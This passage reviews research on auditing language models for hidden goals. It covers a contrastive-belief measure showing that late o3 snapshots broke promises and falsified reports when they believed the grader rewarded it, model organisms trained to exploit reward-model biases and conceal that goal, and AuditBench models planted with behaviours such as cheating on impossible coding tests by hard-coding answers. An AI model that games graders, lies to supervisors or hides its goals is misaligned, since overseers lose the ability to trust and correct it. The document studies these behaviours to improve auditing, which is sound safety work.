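The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated a false claim about what the grader rewards as true. They didn't put the claim in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The documents described what was rewarded, not how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

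A single false belief would be hard to interpret. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. The researchers therefore trained two copies with opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy, the grader $G$ prefers style $f$ and a rival authority $D$, such as the company's leadership, prefers the alternative. In the other copy the preferences are swapped. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the result as

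$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

They applied this to four snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged across 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew during the run, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less.

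The change could also have occurred because later snapshots were better at absorbing the documents. The small gaps in the other pairs don't rule this out, since better absorption would have little effect if the model favoured neither side. The researchers examined this and several other explanations separately and concluded that none accounted for the change.

The most striking result concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either the grader as rewarding task completion and the leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

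| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence that the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded, at least in situations like these. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and it doesn't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

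The method also worked fairly well on models whose goals the researchers knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. In models that Redwood Research trained to cheat on coding tests, the average grader gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in one case, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

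Testing one suspicion in this way took 36 fine-tuned copies of each o3 snapshot for the coding styles alone. Højmark and colleagues think the approach could measure other dispositions, but each would need its own documents and a suitable rival. A failure to find a gap would also be ambiguous, because models sometimes didn't recall the documents during a task, and the researchers had to revise their procedure many times before it gave reliable results. The measurement also can't reveal an influence that nobody included. For example, the researchers say OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for its models, might have affected o3's behaviour more than the grader did.

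## Can auditors find a hidden goal that was planted in a model?

Højmark and colleagues measured a goal they already suspected, but an auditor usually starts with less information. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked four human teams to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams identified the goal.

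Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore repeated it with language models as auditors, which can start from scratch as often as needed, with different tools each time.

### A model trained to please its scorer

The test model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose goal is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused it, describe two stages of training:

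1. The model learned from synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. One was a liking for recipes with chocolate, and another was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why.

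The resulting habits are easy to see. The model puts chocolate into every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. To win, an auditor has to work out the single motive behind them.

The five biases left out of the second stage help show whether the model has such a motive. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built an open version from Llama 3.3 70B and also held back five biases. They trained it on the other biases using preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. This made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often too, although it had only seen descriptions of them. This is good evidence of a learned goal, because separate habits wouldn't have spread to new cases. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, the behaviour didn't spread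 in this way.

One of the invented biases is against answers that admit to flaws in the model's training, so concealment is part of the goal. The replication still needed a separate round of training to make the model conceal the goal reliably. Before that round, when asked why it had given a number both as a percentage and as odds, the model attributed this to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford paper. Afterwards, it described the odds as a helpful way to express probabilities. Automated questioners then almost never got the model to reveal the goal, even when they had been told what it was.

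### Finding the goal or finding its description

Anthropic built its first auditing agents in 2025. The agent that investigated this model could chat with it, search its training data by meaning, and look at sparse dictionary features. In one run, the agent inferred from a feature that the model might recommend bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model.

A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If $n$ runs were independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeded would be

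$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^n$$

This is already 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. So with many runs, the findings probably included the right answer more often than the combining agent chose it. Anthropic also warns that it developed and scored the agents on the same test model, which may have inflated the results.

Training-data search and interpretability tools were both important for winning, but the dictionary's training data gave it a large advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the test model, but failed with one whose training text didn't include the invented documents. The dictionary may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows which documents to include, and there may not be any that describe the goal.

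The open replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had a more hopeful result. They used a dictionary of features that other researchers had trained on ordinary chats with the original Llama model, and looked at the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of these features was also active on the invented documents about reward models, and when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. The habits therefore seem to share something inside the model.

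But the researchers knew all the biases when they picked this feature. In the original Llama, it responds mostly to text about chemistry and technology, and sometimes to text about machine learning. An auditor who read a label like "chemistry terms" would probably move on to the next feature. The researchers don't know whether it would have helped a team that was looking for the goal.

### Reading the motive from activations

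In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. They trained the autoencoder and a new dictionary on general text that did not contain the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the test model had learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon.

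Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These figures can't be compared with the 13% from 2025, because the researchers used a different auditor and changed the grading to give more credit for evidence from activations.

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the autoencoder on the answer. Some of the autoencoder's explanations described the chocolate as a case of "known reward model biases". The dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reason behind it. The autoencoder didn't help agents find significantly more habits either, but it did help them connect a habit to its cause, which is what someone searching for a learned goal needs most.

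The agents may still have depended on the documents. The autoencoder's verbaliser began as a copy of the test model, which had learned from those documents, and the verbaliser's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the autoencoder brought out knowledge the test model already had. That is a legitimate advantage, since an auditor of a real model would also start from a copy of it. However, this test model had learned a written account of its own goal, and a model that acquired a goal purely through rewards might have no such account.

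Agents that could search only the pretraining text did very well with plain text search. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The autoencoder was nearly a distraction for them. Agents that could also search the data from later training stages did worse. They seem to have assumed the problem began in those stages, so they mostly searched the wrong data. The autoencoder did help these agents. The dictionary didn't reliably help in any condition.

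### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

All these results concern one goal and two models trained to have it. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools more broadly. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are closer to goals, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a wish to make users emotionally attached, while others are only habits, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on.

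Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the assistant showed the behaviour. Conversation-trained models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. The researchers report that, when asked, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%.

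To reduce this, they trained one copy of each model to imitate answers that did not reveal the planted behaviour, and another copy with a stricter method that also penalised confessions. The stricter method lowered the confession rates to about 2% and 1%. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession, the benchmark has 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model, and 12 of the 13 sets added one more tool. These are some of the results across all 56 models:

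| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
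| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools therefore needed no access to activations, but most of their advantage came from the document-trained models. When the auditor had these models continue raw text, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs, whichever method was used to discourage confession. This is probably because the models had learned about their behaviour from raw text. As with the search for the Oxford documents, the auditor benefited from a written description of what it was looking for.

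Five of the tools read or changed activations: dictionaries, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words. Researchers call these white-box tools. Their average effect depended on how the models had been trained:

| Models | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Document-trained, milder training against confession | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
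| Document-trained, stricter training | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversation-trained, milder training | Less than 1 point of difference |
| Conversation-trained, stricter training | 3.8 points lower |

In the last group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with only the first group would have made white-box tools look much more effective.

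### Good evidence and wrong conclusions

One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a dictionary. Features for AI governance and for criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed a bias against AI regulation.

The improvement probably isn't luck, because the features clearly led the agent to the right subject. But this is a favourable case, because the model was one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools. Activation oracles did better than the dictionary, succeeding in 14 runs, and two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15.

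The dictionary also found a relevant feature in a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers and presenting it as a complete solution. The feature's label was "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is about as close as a label could reasonably get. After seeing this label, the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. They missed the behaviour because they didn't give the model an impossible problem to see whether it cheated.

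This is understandable, because many harmless models would have a feature for programming problems, and nothing about the label suggests cheating. Someone who already knows the answer can see immediately that the feature is relevant, but the agent had to think of cheating on its own.

The same thing happened with evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but agents interpreted this as flattery. Better descriptions of activations would therefore solve only part of the problem.

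Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent concludes the tool-to-agent gap. Besides misreading the evidence, they found two other causes:

- **Agents don't use the tools enough.** In two thirds of the runs where agents could have the model continue raw text, they never did. A helper model that wrote the prompts for them made this one of the weaker tools into the best one.
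- **Tools can distract agents.** Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and agents then investigated those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them tested ideas they had taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which had nothing to do with the planted behaviours.

The researchers point out that the gap may shrink with more capable auditors. A stronger agent might have thought to give the cheating model an impossible problem. Even so, the gap is a good reason to be careful with studies that judge a tool by its output alone, since the judge usually knows the answer.

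### What planted goals can prove

Planting a goal gives researchers an answer key, which is the main argument for doing it. When Anthropic's comparison of two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no features for deception, nobody could tell whether there were none or the method had missed them. With a planted goal, researchers can count how often auditors miss it. They can also run many auditors from the same starting point to learn which tools help, which they can't do with a single audit of a real model.

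The main objection is that planted goals may be unusually easy to find. Earlier experiments found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 small test models covering three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. For each behaviour, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often.

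In some versions, they trained a finished model further to add the behaviour. In a more realistic version, they altered part of the data for the model's normal preference training, so that the behaviour arose along with everything else the model learned there. They also trained 96 further models, called students, to imitate the answers of a model that already had the behaviour. An auditor that didn't know the behaviour then tried to identify it using activation oracles:

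| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average success |
|---|---|
| All direct training methods together | 41.1% |
| Altered data in normal preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating another model | 16.3% |
| Imitating a model that got the behaviour from added preference training | 6.0% |

A tool's score can therefore fall from respectable to poor even when the behaviour appears just as often. If goals in real models arise during broad training, the lower scores are probably a better guide to how well the tools would find them. However, the experiment used models with about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a concealed goal.

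Narrow data doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In the earlier experiments, mixing in unrelated text made the traces much harder to read. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the oracles' success fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. They suggest that the training examples may be written in an unnatural style, which would leave its own trace. A student learns from another model's ordinary answers, so it wouldn't pick up that style.

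Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two test models that each repeated false claims about baking roughly 71% of the time. One still chatted normally, while the other repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. The logit lens revealed relevant words more often in the model that chatted normally. Across 19 such models, those that kept more of their general knowledge were also easier to read with the logit lens. A tool may therefore fail on a test model because training damaged the model.

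The researchers list AuditBench among the projects that reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared. The latest version of AuditBench also checks for unintended behaviour and for damage to the models' ability to follow instructions.

Training a model to conceal its behaviour also makes it harder to audit. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of two harmless models. A model that acquires a goal by accident might pursue it just as openly, in which case AuditBench's results would overstate how hard the goal is to find. But a capable model that tried to hide its goal could do so better than any of these test models.

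The answer key can be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the odd behaviours Llama already had, so an agent that discovers one gets no credit. Some planted behaviours may also be too faint for a fair test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried an auditing method on seven of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen 3 14B. They first filtered the models by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen model.

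Kane and colleagues also tested the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small, randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has a hidden tendency should need fewer changes to show it openly. If $e_p$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this training, and $e_1$ is the result when all those parameters can change, the measure is

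$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

In a large search of prompts, other researchers had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but they had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

This is encouraging because the difference can't come from an experimenter's training recipe. However, the behaviour was already known, and the method requires examples of whatever the auditor suspects, though they don't have to match exactly. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the researchers used answers that dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing advanced models quickly, and the method still distinguished it from an ordinary Qwen model. An auditor therefore needs a suspicion to start from, but it could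 be a rough one.
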